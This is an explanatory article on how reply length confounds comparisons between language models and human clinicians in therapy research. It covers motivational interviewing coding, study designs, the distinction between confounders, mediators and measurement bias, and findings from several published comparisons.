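# Response length as a confound when comparing language model and human clinician replies in therapy dialogue

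## Comparing model and human replies in therapy

Researchers often test whether a language model can do part of a therapist's work by having someone score its replies and a human clinician's. Models tend to write a paragraph where a clinician in session may say a word or two, and longer replies often score higher on the scales that raters use. When a model scores higher than a clinician, the score alone therefore doesn't show whether the reason is skill or length.

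In a counselling session at a teaching hospital in South India, a client told a psychiatrist that his father used to be drunk by mid-morning. The psychiatrist asked whether he had wanted to do that himself, and the client answered that he neither smoked nor drank until he graduated and was more into sports. The psychiatrist replied, "Okay." In *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models*, Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2026) gave three language models the conversation up to that reply and asked each for the therapist's next turn. Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, wrote a 41-word reply, which said that the client had seen his father struggle with alcohol and had intentionally chosen a different path, with sport in place of smoking and drinking, and that this "sounds like a real commitment to your health and well-being."

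Gemma's reply ties the client's answer back to his father and names a strength that the client had not claimed for himself. It also guesses at his motives, turning his statement that he liked sports into a deliberate decision to live differently from his father. The psychiatrist's "Okay" is a minimal response, a very short reply that lets the client go on. The client then mentioned hockey and badminton, after which the psychiatrist summarized the whole story in one long turn and asked how the client saw his own drinking.

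Gemma's 41-word reply would almost certainly score higher than the psychiatrist's "Okay" on the scale that Jha and colleagues used, because "Okay" scores nothing. They acknowledge that "yeah" can be the more natural and helpful reply even though it receives no code. The psychiatrist is terser here than usual, but a gap of about forty words is typical for Gemma. Across 34 recorded sessions, the psychiatrist's median reply was 7 words long, compared with 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 45 for Gemma 3 and 45.8 for Grok 3.

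### What a coding scale records

A therapy coding scale is a set of rules for scoring what a therapist said. Trained raters, or coders, apply the rules to a recording or transcript. When a counselling method seems to fail in a clinical trial, researchers need these scores to help tell whether the method itself failed or the counsellors didn't practise it properly. Researchers call proper practice of the method treatment integrity, or fidelity. Supervisors use the same scores to give trainees feedback.

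The Indian study used the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity (MITI) code as its scale. Motivational interviewing (MI) is a counselling method in which the therapist draws out the client's own reasons for changing something, such as drinking or diet, and avoids arguing for the change. Practitioners call the client's statements in favour of changing "change talk" and statements against it "sustain talk".

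Therapists do much of their work through questions and reflections. An open question invites the client to elaborate ("What do you think your mother really wants?"), while a closed one needs only a yes, a no or a fact. A reflection is a statement that gives back what the client has said. In *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1*, Moyers, Manuel and Ernst (2015) give the example of a client whose insurance is about to go up because of someone else's third speeding ticket. "You're furious about this" is a simple reflection because it adds little to what the client said. "This is the last straw for you" is a complex reflection because it adds meaning, even though it is only seven words long. Sometimes a reflection differs from a question only in grammar, as with "You're having a hard time" and "Are you having a hard time?"

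MITI coders normally work on a random 20-minute segment of a session and produce two kinds of score from it. Behaviour counts are tallies. The coder marks each time the therapist asks a question, offers a simple or complex reflection, affirms a strength, gives information, confronts the client and so on, ten behaviours in all, without judging how well each one fitted the moment. Coders first divide the therapist's speech into turns. A turn, which the manual calls a volley, is everything the therapist says between two client contributions, and a passing "yeah" from the client does not end it. An utterance is one complete thought within a turn, and it is the utterance that receives the code. "You are worried about your drinking; has this been a problem before?" is one turn with two utterances, a reflection and a question. (Jha and colleagues use "utterance" for a whole turn, so their 7 and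 45 words are words per turn.)

Coders base global scores on their overall impression of the whole segment. They score each of four dimensions from 1 to 5, starting from 3 and moving up or down: how actively the clinician encouraged change talk, how well the clinician avoided dwelling on sustain talk, how far the clinician and client shared power (Partnership), and how well the clinician grasped the client's point of view (Empathy).

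Length affects behaviour counts and global scores differently. A longer turn has room for more behaviours that a coder can count, while a global score depends more on how the coder interprets the extra words. A long reply may show a deep understanding of the client, or it may look like taking over. The manual lists dominating the conversation among the signs of the lowest Partnership score.

Studies usually reduce the tallies to summary figures. The reflection-to-question ratio is total reflections divided by total questions, and the complex reflection percentage is the share of all reflections that are complex. Moyers and colleagues suggest a ratio of 1 and 40% complex reflections as "fair", and a ratio of 2 and 50% as "good". They add that these thresholds rest on expert opinion and lack validity data.

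The MITI scores only the therapist. Its developers left out client change talk to keep the system brief, as they note in *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity (MITI) code 4.2*, a web page from CASAA, the University of New Mexico centre behind the scale. A high score is evidence that the therapist did what MI prescribes, but not of how the client responded. Jha and colleagues defend measuring fidelity as a first step because MI-adherent behaviour by therapists leads to more change talk, which in turn predicts improvement. That is a fair argument for human therapists, in whom researchers observed the link, but it is less clear that it applies to a therapist who answers nearly every remark with a paragraph.

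Some scales use ratings instead of counts. The Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, for example, measures skill in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured treatment that helps people notice and change unhelpful thoughts and behaviour. *Therapy as an NLP Task* (Iftikhar, Ransom and colleagues, 2024) describes its 11 items, including collaboration, pacing and understanding. Raters score each item from 0 to 6, and a total of 40 out of 66 indicates good competence. Other studies use no coding scale and ask raters how empathic a reply is or which of two replies they prefer. The rater may also be an automated judge, a language model that scores the replies.

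### Three study designs

Researchers have to decide whether the model and the clinician will reply to a written case, a past session or a live client. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, a systematic review from August 2026, found all three among ten studies of models in treatment support, not all of which had a human comparator. Five used vignettes, one worked retrospectively from psychotherapy transcripts and four were prospective.

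**Single written replies.** The clinician and the model each write one reply to the same text, which may be a vignette (a short invented case) or a real question. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared therapists' written answers to real patient questions with answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama. This design controls for the client's words and the medium, but not for length unless the researchers set a limit. A therapist stops when the point seems made or time runs out, whereas the length of a model's reply depends on its training and instructions. Neither has to keep the reply short to let a client speak. Iftikhar and colleagues object more broadly that therapy is a continuous dialogue, and that an isolated reply reveals little about how either side would handle a session.

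*Mind Companion* (2026), a paper on a conversational agent for psychotherapy, used a design partway between a written case and a full session. Eleven raters compared a therapist's original reply at some point in a session with the reply GPT-5.2 generated for the same point. The researchers randomised the order and hid who wrote each reply, but raters could still see how long the replies were. If one reply in most pairs is much longer, raters may guess where it came from or simply like it better. The therapist was also not trying to win a comparison, and could say more later in the session.

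In a **replayed transcript**, a model's replies replace the therapist's turns throughout a recorded session, while the client's words stay the same. Jha and colleagues kept the opening exchanges and replaced every later turn by the psychiatrist. For each reply, they gave the model the real conversation up to that point, including the psychiatrist's actual turns but none of the model's earlier replies, so that the input would stay coherent. Coders can then score the resulting transcript as they would any session.

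The design fixes the client's words and the number of turns, but reply length varies because the psychiatrist was talking and the model was writing. Unlike the model, the psychiatrist had to keep up the rhythm of a conversation with someone who could interrupt at any moment. The client also can't react to what the model writes. He mentions hockey and badminton after Gemma's 41 words just as he did after "Okay". The transcript would look the same even if the longer reply would have made him lose his train of thought or reveal something he had never told anyone. Because the number of turns is fixed, a model that triples the length of each turn also triples the therapist's words over the session, while the client's stay constant.

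Jha and colleagues addressed time pressure on the clinician separately, by adding a second set of transcripts for which a psychiatrist wrote the best replies she could without a time limit. They write that the recorded sessions compare the models with a specialist's usual performance, while the written transcripts compare them with a specialist's best.

Iftikhar and colleagues replayed sessions differently. Their sessions came from an online service where volunteers trained in CBT counsel people by text chat, so the counselors had typed their replies too. For each of 27 sessions, the researchers held a new conversation with a model, choosing at each step whichever of the client's original messages best fit the model's question. This let the model follow its own line of questioning, but gave the researchers some discretion over the client's replies. They decided against a live experiment because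 it would have exposed vulnerable people to an unvetted system.

In live-session studies, real clients talk to the model, and in the strongest version other clients talk to a clinician under the same conditions. *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised, double-blind trial of this kind, run for Limbic, the company whose product was being tested. According to Emora Health's *AI outperformed therapists what parents should know*, 227 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety each had one CBT session by text with a plain language model, the same model plus Limbic's added software, or one of six licensed therapists. Random assignment makes the groups of clients alike on average, and text keeps the medium the same.

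In a live session, the client's words are no longer fixed, so reply length can affect the course of the session as well as the score. A client who receives a long paragraph has to read it, and may answer only part of it or write less in return. A human therapist has to type while the client waits, and so has a reason to be brief that a model does not. These effects occur in any real use of the system, and the live session is the only one of the three designs in which they can be observed.

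A live study can also lack its own human comparison group. For *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, Arthur Bran Herbener and colleagues gave 65 university students one 30-minute CBT session each with a chatbot, then compared the chatbot's scores with pooled scores of human practitioners from 18 earlier studies that had used the same scale. Dolan (2026), in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*, reports two further complications: the raters knew they were scoring a machine, and they scored transcripts with a scale meant for audio or video. Reply length can't be compared at all, because the study produced no human replies of its own.

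### Length as a confound

Suppose two anglers compare lures, but one fishes for an hour and the other fishes for six and catches more. The second angler's lure may well be better, but the five extra hours may also explain the whole difference. Time is a confound here because the anglers cannot tell from the catch alone which explanation is right. Lancaster University's glossary entry *Confound* (2019) applies the term when a result has two or more explanations, usually because the researchers could not control some other variable. According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong (2016), a confounding variable must differ on average between the groups. If each angler had stayed late on some days and left early on others, their average hours would have been roughly equal and time would not have been a confound.

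Therapists' replies vary in length, but models write more on average, so the difference does not even out over many replies. A comparison of the two therefore varies length along with whatever skill it was meant to test. When the model scores higher, its replies may show a better understanding of the client, or they may simply give raters more to credit, or both. Matching the replies for length is not an obvious remedy, because writing long replies is part of how the model behaves, and a client would have to read or listen to them. A higher score also doesn't establish that the replies are better for the client, since the extra words may raise the score without helping the client, or while doing harm. Whether to control for length depends on whether the study is meant to measure skill apart from length, ratings of the replies as written, or benefit to the client.

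## Deciding whether length should count

"Confound" is a loose term for the role of length in these comparisons. A model may write long replies by default. It may write more than the clinician because the researchers gave it more time, or let it type while the clinician had to speak. Or the scorer may reward longer replies even when the extra words add nothing. Statisticians have separate names for these cases, and a correction that works for one can give a wrong answer in another.

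### Mediator, confounder and measurement bias

A mediator is a step on the way from a cause to its effect. Suppose a clinic replaces its text counsellors with a model, the model writes more, and clients feel better understood because the longer replies respond to more of what they said. Length is then a mediator, and adjusting for it would remove part of the improvement the model produced. The clinic needs the total difference between the model's scores and the clinicians', without any adjustment for length.

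Strictly, a confounder is something that influences the result and differs between the groups, without being a consequence of the thing under study. In a therapy comparison, the most likely confounders are the conditions under which each side replied, such as speech or typing, time pressure and instructions. In Jha and colleagues' recorded sessions, the psychiatrist spoke under time pressure and the models wrote without any. Those conditions would probably have made the replies differ in length even if a second psychiatrist had written them instead of the models.

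Here the confounder is the conditions under which the replies were written, and length is one way those conditions affect the score. More time to think may also improve a reply without making it longer, so trimming the model's replies to match the clinician's would leave part of the unfairness in place. Researchers in this position need to estimate the gap in scores that would appear if both sides had the same medium, time and instructions, with length free to vary. If the model still wrote twice as much as the clinician, the extra length would be attributable to the model rather than to the conditions.

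Which conditions to equalise depends partly on the purpose of the comparison. A model never has another client waiting. A manager considering buying one will count that as an advantage, but a researcher studying whether the model understands people better than a psychiatrist does will want to control for it.

Measurement bias occurs when a score depends partly on something it isn't supposed to measure. If a rater gives a 60-word reply more credit for empathy than a 10-word reply that shows the same grasp of the client, part of the score reflects length rather than empathy. Ideally, researchers would use a rater without this bias. Otherwise, they can try to estimate the equal-length difference, which is the gap in scores that would remain if both sides' replies had the same length. This adjustment removes the unearned credit, but also any credit the extra words deserved. The result can also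 depend on the length they choose. A model held to 7 words and a psychiatrist asked for 45 are both writing outside their usual range of lengths.

All of this can happen in a single study. Unequal conditions are easy to spot if the researchers report who had how much time. It is much harder to tell whether length is a mediator or the scorer is biased, because longer replies get higher scores in both cases. To tell these apart, researchers also have to look at what happens to the clients.

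### An invented study

In a hypothetical text-counselling service, counsellors each handle three chats at once and average 20 words per reply. Researchers have a model answer 200 past client messages with no length limit, and its replies average 80 words. Raters score every reply from 0 to 100 without knowing who wrote it. The counsellors average 50 and the model averages 62, a total difference of 12 points in the model's favour.

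Now suppose that every extra 10 words raises a reply's score by 3 points, whoever wrote it. The model's 60 extra words are then worth 18 points, more than its whole lead. If the counsellors had also written 80 words, they would have scored 68, so the equal-length difference is 6 points in the counsellors' favour. In a real study, researchers would not know the effect of length for certain, and scores would probably level off as replies got longer.

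The researchers next ask the counsellors to answer the same messages again, this time with no other chats open and with the same instructions as the model. The counsellors now write 50 words and score 61 on average. Of their 11-point gain, 9 points come from the 30 extra words and 2 from having time to think. Under these equal conditions, the model leads by 1 point. If the researchers also lengthen the counsellors' new replies to 80 words, the counsellors score 70 and lead by 8.

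| Comparison | Counsellors | Model | Model minus counsellors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies as they come | 50 | 62 | +12 |
| Equal conditions, length free | 61 | 62 | +1 |
| Equal length, original conditions | 68 | 62 | −6 |
| Equal length and equal conditions | 70 | 62 | −8 |

These figures are all correct, but they suit different purposes. A manager choosing between keeping the counsellors as they now work and replacing them with the model should use the 12-point lead, provided that the score reflects something clients care about. If she could afford to give each counsellor one chat at a time, the relevant lead is 1 point, because most of the 12-point lead came from understaffing rather than the model's skill. A researcher who wants to claim that the model is the better counsellor has only the 1-point lead as evidence, and even that doesn't support the claim if the raters' preference for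 long replies has nothing to do with good counselling.

Whether length should count therefore depends on why scores rise by 3 points per 10 extra words, which we can't tell from the raters' scores alone. Longer replies may do clients more good, in which case comparing replies of equal length removes a real advantage. But if raters merely like longer replies, the 12-point lead is an artefact.

*Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists* (Lamm, Herbener and colleagues, 2026) compared four psychologists with Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, under fairly close to equal conditions. Both answered invented messages from patients in an online CBT programme for functional somatic disorder, a condition of persistent physical symptoms that no other diagnosis explains better. Both received the same outline of the treatment and the same instruction to write 800 to 1,200 characters,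 and the psychologists had at most 30 minutes per message. Both exceeded that range, with median lengths of 1,587 characters for the psychologists and 1,674 for the model.

The 54 clinicians who rated five pairs of these replies scored their overall quality almost equally, at 3.96 out of 5 for the psychologists and 4.00 for the model. On empathy, the model scored 4.31 and the psychologists 4.08. Length probably doesn't explain the gap in empathy, since the replies differed in length by only about 5%. However, five pairs is a very small sample, and Llama 3.1 dates from 2024. Raters also described the model's replies as polished but generic and at times excessively empathetic, so it is doubtful that a higher empathy score means a better reply.

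### Do longer replies help clients?

Counsellor training treats brevity as a skill. Qi (2026) explains in *When Less Is More* that a minimal response such as "I see" shows clients that the counsellor is listening. A long reply at the same moment may cut them off. Counsellors seem to use minimal responses much more often in speech than in text. By Qi's count, they made up about 21% of counsellor turns in a collection of face-to-face MI sessions, but only 4% to 5% in two collections of text-chat counselling, one Chinese and one Japanese. Clinicians have less use for such responses when typing, so the case for very short replies is weaker in writing than in speech.

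Qi picked 584 moments in text counselling chats at which the counsellor had given a minimal response, and asked GPT-5.4 for the next reply. Without a specific instruction to be brief, it never gave a minimal response. Two other language models then rated how likely each reply was to interrupt the client, from 0 to 5. GPT-5.4's replies averaged 3.6 in Chinese and 2.8 in Japanese, while the counsellors' own were close to zero. This is some evidence that models talk when they should listen, but no client received these replies. Qi also chose only moments at which the counsellor had kept the reply short, so the test could not detect the opposite mistake of saying too little.

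Research on silence offers weak support for the same conclusion. In *How Silence Contributes to the Performance of Sincerity in Psychotherapy*, Berger and Rae (2023) report that some studies have found moderate silence to be associated with better outcomes, but they criticise those studies for ignoring the role the silence played in the conversation.

The content of the extra words also matters, and it often includes a question. In two collections of counselling dialogues generated by language models, Qi found that 44% and 67% of the counsellor's turns ended with a question mark. Williams (2023), in *The use of questions in psychotherapy*, reviewed research on the immediate effects of questions and found mixed results. Open questions in particular can lead clients to express and explore more emotion, but questions may also be associated with clients seeing the therapist as less empathic and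 less helpful, and the session as less smooth. A model that ends every paragraph with a question could therefore score well on a scale that counts open questions and still tire the client.

The other common ingredient is reflection. Elliott and colleagues (2023), in *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective*, combined 43 samples and found virtually no relation between the presence of empathic reflections and how well therapy worked, whether measured within the session, just after it or at the end of treatment. Support for reflections that summarise and for those that pick up change talk was weak and not statistically significant. Elliott and colleagues suspect that a reflection's effect depends on how well it fits the opening the client offers, and on how the therapist adjusts when the client confirms or rejects it. Gemma's 41-word reply might earn credit for a complex reflection,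 but this evidence suggests that the credit alone predicts little about the client. The evidence doesn't suggest that such reflections do harm either.

#### Talking less in MI training

MI teachers want trainees to talk less and listen more. Hershberger, Pei and colleagues (2024), in *Motivational interviewing skills practice enhanced with artificial intelligence*, tested ReadMI, a program that measures the doctor's share of the talking and counts questions and reflections. 125 medical students worked in pairs, taking turns as doctor and patient in role-plays of seven or eight minutes. Each student played the doctor twice and heard a facilitator's comments in between. About half also saw ReadMI's figures for their first attempt.

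Between the first and second attempts, the doctor's share of the talking time fell from 48.2% to 41.8%. It fell from 46.1% to 40.1% among students who saw the figures and from 50.4% to 43.5% among those who didn't. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups' changes, so the drop can't be attributed to the software. The facilitators' comments or just having a second try may have caused it. The average number of open questions rose from 6.8 to 8.3, while reflections changed little, from 6.1 to 6.5.

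In earlier work with the same program, Hershberger and colleagues reported that doctors who did more of the talking asked fewer open questions and made fewer reflections. That seems at odds with the idea that longer turns leave room for more of the behaviours that coders count. One likely reason is that a doctor who lectures in an eight-minute role-play uses up time in which the patient could have said something worth reflecting. In a replayed transcript, the client says the same things however much the model writes, so the model can use the extra room in longer turns without losing material to reflect.

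The ReadMI trial supports a concern about talk share in live conversation, but it can't establish that talking less is better for patients, because fellow students played the patients and nobody measured whether anyone changed a habit. The trial shows what teachers of motivational interviewing want and how quickly students can do it.

#### Longer messages in text counselling

Written treatment is different because a long message doesn't keep anyone else from speaking. Clients can read it when they like, skim it or come back to it. The best evidence for longer messages comes from online programmes in which clients work through self-help material and a therapist sends written feedback. *A secondary analysis investigating therapist-effects in a guided internet-based intervention* (2026) examined two trials of such a programme for adults with symptoms of depression. Some therapists wrote much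 more than others, and differences between therapists accounted for 48% of the variation in message length in one trial and 61% in the other.

In both trials, longer feedback was associated with fewer clients dropping out. In one, therapists who generally wrote more lost fewer clients (odds ratio 0.43, where 1 would mean no association). In the other, clients were less likely to leave when their therapist wrote more than usual (odds ratio 0.78). Keeping people in treatment is important, so this finding deserves as much weight as the warnings about long replies in speech. But length had no clear association with symptom change or response to treatment in either trial.

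*Two-way messaging therapy for depression and anxiety* (2020) reports the opposite pattern among clients who exchanged written messages with a therapist. Clients who recovered were more likely to write to their therapists every week. Therapists wrote more words per week on average to clients who did not recover, apparently to engage them.

Longer messages are associated with clients staying in treatment but also with clients not recovering. It is more plausible that the client's state influences both message length and outcome, making it a confounder in the strict sense, than that longer messages cause both results. A client who does all the homework gives the therapist plenty to write about and was likely to stay anyway. Therapists may also send long, worried messages to a client who has gone quiet and was already likely to do badly. Neither study assigned message length at random, so we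 can't tell from them what would have happened if the same therapist had written the same client half as much.

#### The Stockholm trial

In a Swedish trial reported in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026) randomly assigned 263 adults to six groups and measured their symptoms. Five groups worked through the same nine-week online programme, and the sixth was on a waiting list. Four of the five also received written feedback on their homework about once a week, two from a language model and two from human therapists. The researchers told half of the clients who received feedback the truth about who wrote it and misled the rest. A psychologist checked each of the model's messages before it was sent and changed none.

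The trial's entry in the public ISRCTN register, *Can artificial intelligence provide effective feedback in online therapy for social anxiety?* (2026), gives a planned length of about 200 to 350 words per message for both the model and the humans, who were to follow the same clinical guidelines. If the messages kept to the plan, length was not much of a confound. But the article reports no measured lengths, and in Lamm and colleagues' experiment both sides exceeded their target length.

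Social anxiety fell substantially with either kind of feedback, from about 40 points to the high 20s on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 68. After treatment, clients who received the model's feedback scored 1.15 points worse than those who received human feedback, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.62 points better to 5.91 points worse. Hlynsson and colleagues had decided in advance to accept a shortfall of up to 3.32 points, so the trial failed to establish that the model's feedback was no worse than a therapist's. It also failed to establish that the model's feedback was worse. Only 96 of the 176 clients in the feedback groups completed the final questionnaire, and among them the gap was larger, at 3.12 points.

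The comparison with the group that did the programme alone is more informative about length. These clients received no feedback, and they ended up about 1 point better than those who had a message every week. The difference was well within chance, with an interval from 4.69 points in favour of feedback to 6.60 against it. The researchers had planned the trial expecting feedback to help by 0.46 standard deviations, or about 5 points, which is slightly more than this interval allows. The comparison is shaky because only 20 of the 44 people who worked alone completed the final questionnaire. Still, if a few hundred words a week had no detectable benefit over none, an extra fifty words per message are unlikely to matter much to symptoms in a programme like this one. The result also weakens the comparison between model and human, since two kinds of feedback will produce similar outcomes if neither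 has much effect.

Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026) reports that several people who had received the model's feedback wrote back that no one had ever understood them so well. They would presumably have rated it highly for empathy. As a group, though, the clients who received the model's feedback did not improve more than the others, and their ratings of their relationship with whoever wrote to them did not differ detectably from those of clients with a human therapist.

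Because the plan set the same length for both sides, the trial can't show whether short messages would have done as well as long ones. To find out, researchers could give one model two length limits, randomly assign clients to the short or the long version, and track their symptoms, dropout and ratings.

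## Measuring reply length and the size of the gap

Published comparisons measure length in words per turn, words per utterance, words per session or characters, and some report only a statistical test of which side wrote more. The same transcript can show a threefold or a twentyfold gap, depending on the measure.

### One session measured several ways

In a hypothetical session, a therapist speaks ten times. Five turns are a single word, such as "okay" or "right", and the other five contain 3, 8, 14, 30 and 60 words. The mean is 12 words per turn and the median is 2. A model then rewrites each turn in about 40 words, so its mean and median are both about 40. Its replies are therefore a little over three times as long as the therapist's by the mean, but about twenty times as long by the median.

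The median better describes the length of the reply a client typically hears, while the mean better reflects how much the therapist talks overall. The 60-word turn contains half of the therapist's words, but the median would stay the same even if that turn grew to 600 words.

Jha and colleagues report that the psychiatrist's median reply was 7 words, but they also report 10.6 words per turn for the same sessions. The second figure is probably the median of the session averages. Gemma's 45 words are more than six times the first figure and about four times the second. A fair ratio requires calculating Gemma's and the psychiatrist's reply lengths in the same way.

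Totals cause a different problem because they can hide a gap in reply length. Suppose the invented client now talks to the model live and leaves after three replies of 40 words each. The model has written 120 words, as many as the therapist, so a comparison of words per session would find no gap.

| | Therapist | Model, replayed | Model, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Mean words per turn | 12 | 40 | 40 |
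| Median words per turn | 2 | 40 | 40 |
| Words per session | 120 | 400 | 120 |
| Client's words | 200 | 200 | 60 |
| Therapist's or model's share of all words | 38% | 67% | 67% |

In *DiaCBT* (2025), a paper on training models with CBT dialogues, a model without counselling training averaged 6.72 turns of 61.15 words per session, while one trained on counselling dialogues averaged 12.05 turns of 31.13 words. The first model's turns were about twice as long, but multiplying turns by words per turn gives about 411 and 375 words per session, a difference of only about a tenth.

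The therapist's share of all words doesn't depend on how long the session lasts, but it does depend on how much the client talks. In 100 spoken sessions in *Assessing the accuracy of automatic speech recognition for psychotherapy*, therapists averaged 2,909 words and patients 3,665, so the therapists' share was about 44%. Individual therapists ranged from 547 words to 6,213, so a study with one clinician may have an unusually quiet or talkative one.

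Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo (2026), in *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen*, had four models advise simulated caregivers who had just learned of a relative's dementia. The models wrote between 1.79 and 3.26 words for each word from the caregiver, or 64% to 77% of all words. Their replies averaged 276 to 587 words, which implies that the caregivers, played by GPT-4.1, wrote about 150 to 190 words at a time. A distressed person typing on a phone would probably write far less, and the models' share would then be higher unless the models also shortened their replies. The study had no human advisers, so it can't show how large the gap with clinicians would be.

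Words per utterance is useful more narrowly for finding out whether a model expresses more thoughts per turn or uses more words for each. A 40-word reply made up of a reflection, an affirmation and a question averages about 13 words per utterance, no more than an ordinary spoken sentence, so its extra length comes from doing three things in one turn. However, someone has to divide every turn into utterances before counting, and two people may divide the same turn differently.

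### Speech, translation and formatting

The count also depends on how the transcriber divides the conversation into lines. If a client murmurs "mm-hm" twice during a therapist's 60-word turn and the transcriber gives each murmur its own line, software will count three therapist turns of about 20 words each. Under the MITI rules, it is still one turn. In text chat, people often send one thought as several messages, so Qi merged consecutive messages from the same speaker before counting. Without that step, a counsellor who sends three short messages in a row would appear to give shorter replies than a model that puts the same words in one message.

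Speech and text differ in total words per session as well as turn length. The 100 spoken sessions lasted 45 minutes on average and contained about 6,570 words from both speakers. The 148,800 crisis-counselling chats in *Adapting from Downturns* (2026) also lasted 45 minutes on average, but contained roughly 600 words (28 messages of 22 words). The two services treated different people for different reasons, but a tenfold difference is too large to ignore when comparing spoken replies with typed ones. Transcripts of speech may also include "ums" and false starts, which add words that a typed reply would not contain.

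A speaking therapist can also nod or wait, which adds no words to a transcript, so an attentive therapist can look almost absent on the page. *Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026) compares text-only models with transcripts of spoken therapy, and acknowledges that this mismatch alters the pacing of the conversation and may explain some of the differences it found.

Translation can change word counts because languages divide meaning into words differently. Jha and colleagues, who work in Bengaluru, translated any recorded session that was not in English. In Kannada, the city's main language, a single verb can express what takes three or four words in English. A translator may also drop hesitations or expand a clipped remark into a full sentence. These changes could create or hide a gap of 20%, but they couldn't plausibly turn 45 words into 7. Words are awkward to count in Chinese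 and Japanese, which don't put spaces between them. Qi therefore searched for short replies with a limit of 15 characters in those languages and 10 words in English, though the two limits can't be converted exactly.

Formatting is mostly a problem in the model's replies. A list of six tips and a paragraph may contain the same number of words, but the list is quicker to scan and looks more like a leaflet than someone talking. Counting software may also treat bullets, list numbers, emojis and the asterisks that mark bold type as words. Researchers can easily strip these symbols before counting and record separately how many replies contain a list.

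### The gaps researchers have found

In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025) scripted two text scenarios of five or six client messages each. In one, the client was torn between a girlfriend and disapproving parents. In the other, a client with symptoms of depression and social anxiety became suicidal. Seventeen licensed therapists typed a reply to each message as if they were texting a real person, and the May 2024 versions of seven chatbots received the same messages. The client's messages did not change in response to the replies.

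Over both scenarios combined, the therapists wrote an average of 392.5 words and the chatbots 1,414.9, about 3.6 times as many. With 11 client messages to answer, that is roughly 36 words per reply for therapists and 129 for chatbots. If we pair every therapist with every chatbot, the therapist wrote more in only about 10 of the 119 pairs. The chatbots also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 878 words. They included general assistants such as ChatGPT and companion apps such as Pi, which gave shorter replies, so the chatbot average may not be typical of any of them.

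Two raters coded the techniques in each message. On average, the chatbots made suggestions 7.4 times and the therapists 3.0 times, while the therapists asked the client to elaborate 6.6 times and the chatbots 3.4 times. Length may explain part of the difference in suggestions, but it can't explain why the therapists asked clients to elaborate about twice as often, since they used little more than a quarter as many words.

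The finding that chatbots ask fewer questions than clinicians may also be out of date. Baldo and colleagues gave three models from 2026 a detailed clinical prompt and found that they asked for information more often than human clinicians did at the same points in recorded sessions. Scholich and colleagues' chatbots were older and received only the client's messages, so either the newer models or the prompt could explain the reversal.

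The therapists then read replies from ChatGPT, Pi and Replika, another companion app, without knowing which was which. Several preferred short, conversational replies to long ones that sounded like a textbook. One said that a suicidal client needs the emergency number in the first sentence, because someone under that much stress is "not gonna be reading all of this text." But their preferences evidently depended on more than length, since ChatGPT, the wordier assistant, ranked first of the three in the suicide scenario. It ranked last in the relationship scenario, though the differences there were not statistically significant.

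Wang and colleagues found a length gap in a setting further from therapy: Counsel Chat, a public forum where licensed therapists answer questions about mental health. They put each of 845 questions from the forum to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama three times, with no other instructions, to imitate ordinary use. All three models wrote significantly longer answers than the therapists had posted.

It is hard to tell how large that gap is in number of words, because the paper shows the lengths only in a graph and reports the difference as a rank-biserial correlation. This is the share of all possible pairs of model and therapist answers in which the model's is longer, minus the share in which the therapist's is longer. It was 0.96 for ChatGPT, 0.95 for Llama and 0.66 for Gemini. If we ignore ties, ChatGPT and Llama wrote the longer answer in about 98% of pairs and Gemini in 83%. The gap was therefore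 very consistent, at least for ChatGPT and Llama, but a correlation of 0.96 could arise whether ChatGPT's answers were five times as long as the therapists' or only 1.5 times as long.

Length affects how to interpret several of Wang and colleagues' other findings. The models used more hedging expressions, such as "possibly", but the researchers counted these per answer, and longer answers have more room for them. The models also used fewer first-person pronouns, which is more informative because their answers were longer. The therapists' answers scored as easier to read than those of all three models, although the paper's abstract describes the models' answers as more readable.

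*Alignment of Large Language Model Responses With Human Therapists in Motivational Interviewing* (Teferra, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts of 154 motivational interviewing sessions from public videos, which were a mixture of teaching demonstrations, role-plays and real counselling. GPT-4o mini wrote a reply for each of the 3,706 therapist turns. The article describes these replies as "substantially longer" than the therapists' but gives the word counts only in an appendix.

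Teferra and colleagues set a limit of 500 tokens per reply, "to approximate therapist utterance". A token is a word or part of a word, and 500 tokens is about 375 English words. A therapist speaking at the average rate in the 100 recorded sessions, about 145 words a minute, would need over two and a half minutes to say that much. This is far longer than a normal turn, so the limit can cut off extremely long replies but does almost nothing to make replies resemble a therapist's.

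The researchers warn that the model's verbosity may have influenced both of their measures. The model averaged 0.29 on cosine similarity, which compares the meaning of two texts numerically (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no similarity). It averaged 0.72 on DeepEval, an automated judge that scored from 0 to 1 how well a reply fitted the conversation. Length may have lowered the first score and raised the second. A paragraph is unlikely to closely match the meaning of "Mm-hm, go on", even if it suits the conversation, but DeepEval may score it higher for covering more of what the client said. If so, length explains part of the contrast between low similarity and good fit, but we can't determine how much from this study.

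### How much of the gap comes from the task

The model wrote more in every one of these comparisons and in *When ELIZA meets therapists*, where ChatGPT's replies were 1.91 times as long as the therapists'. Therapists speaking rather than writing can't fully explain the gap, since those in that study, in Scholich and colleagues' and in Wang and colleagues' all wrote their replies. But speech probably explains much of the wider gap in Jha and colleagues' recorded sessions.

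Instructions probably matter at least as much. Scholich and colleagues asked their therapists to reply as if by text message, which most people take as a cue to be brief, but didn't ask the chatbots to do the same. Wang and colleagues set no length for the models either. When Lamm and colleagues gave psychologists and a model the same target length, their median reply lengths differed by only about 5%.

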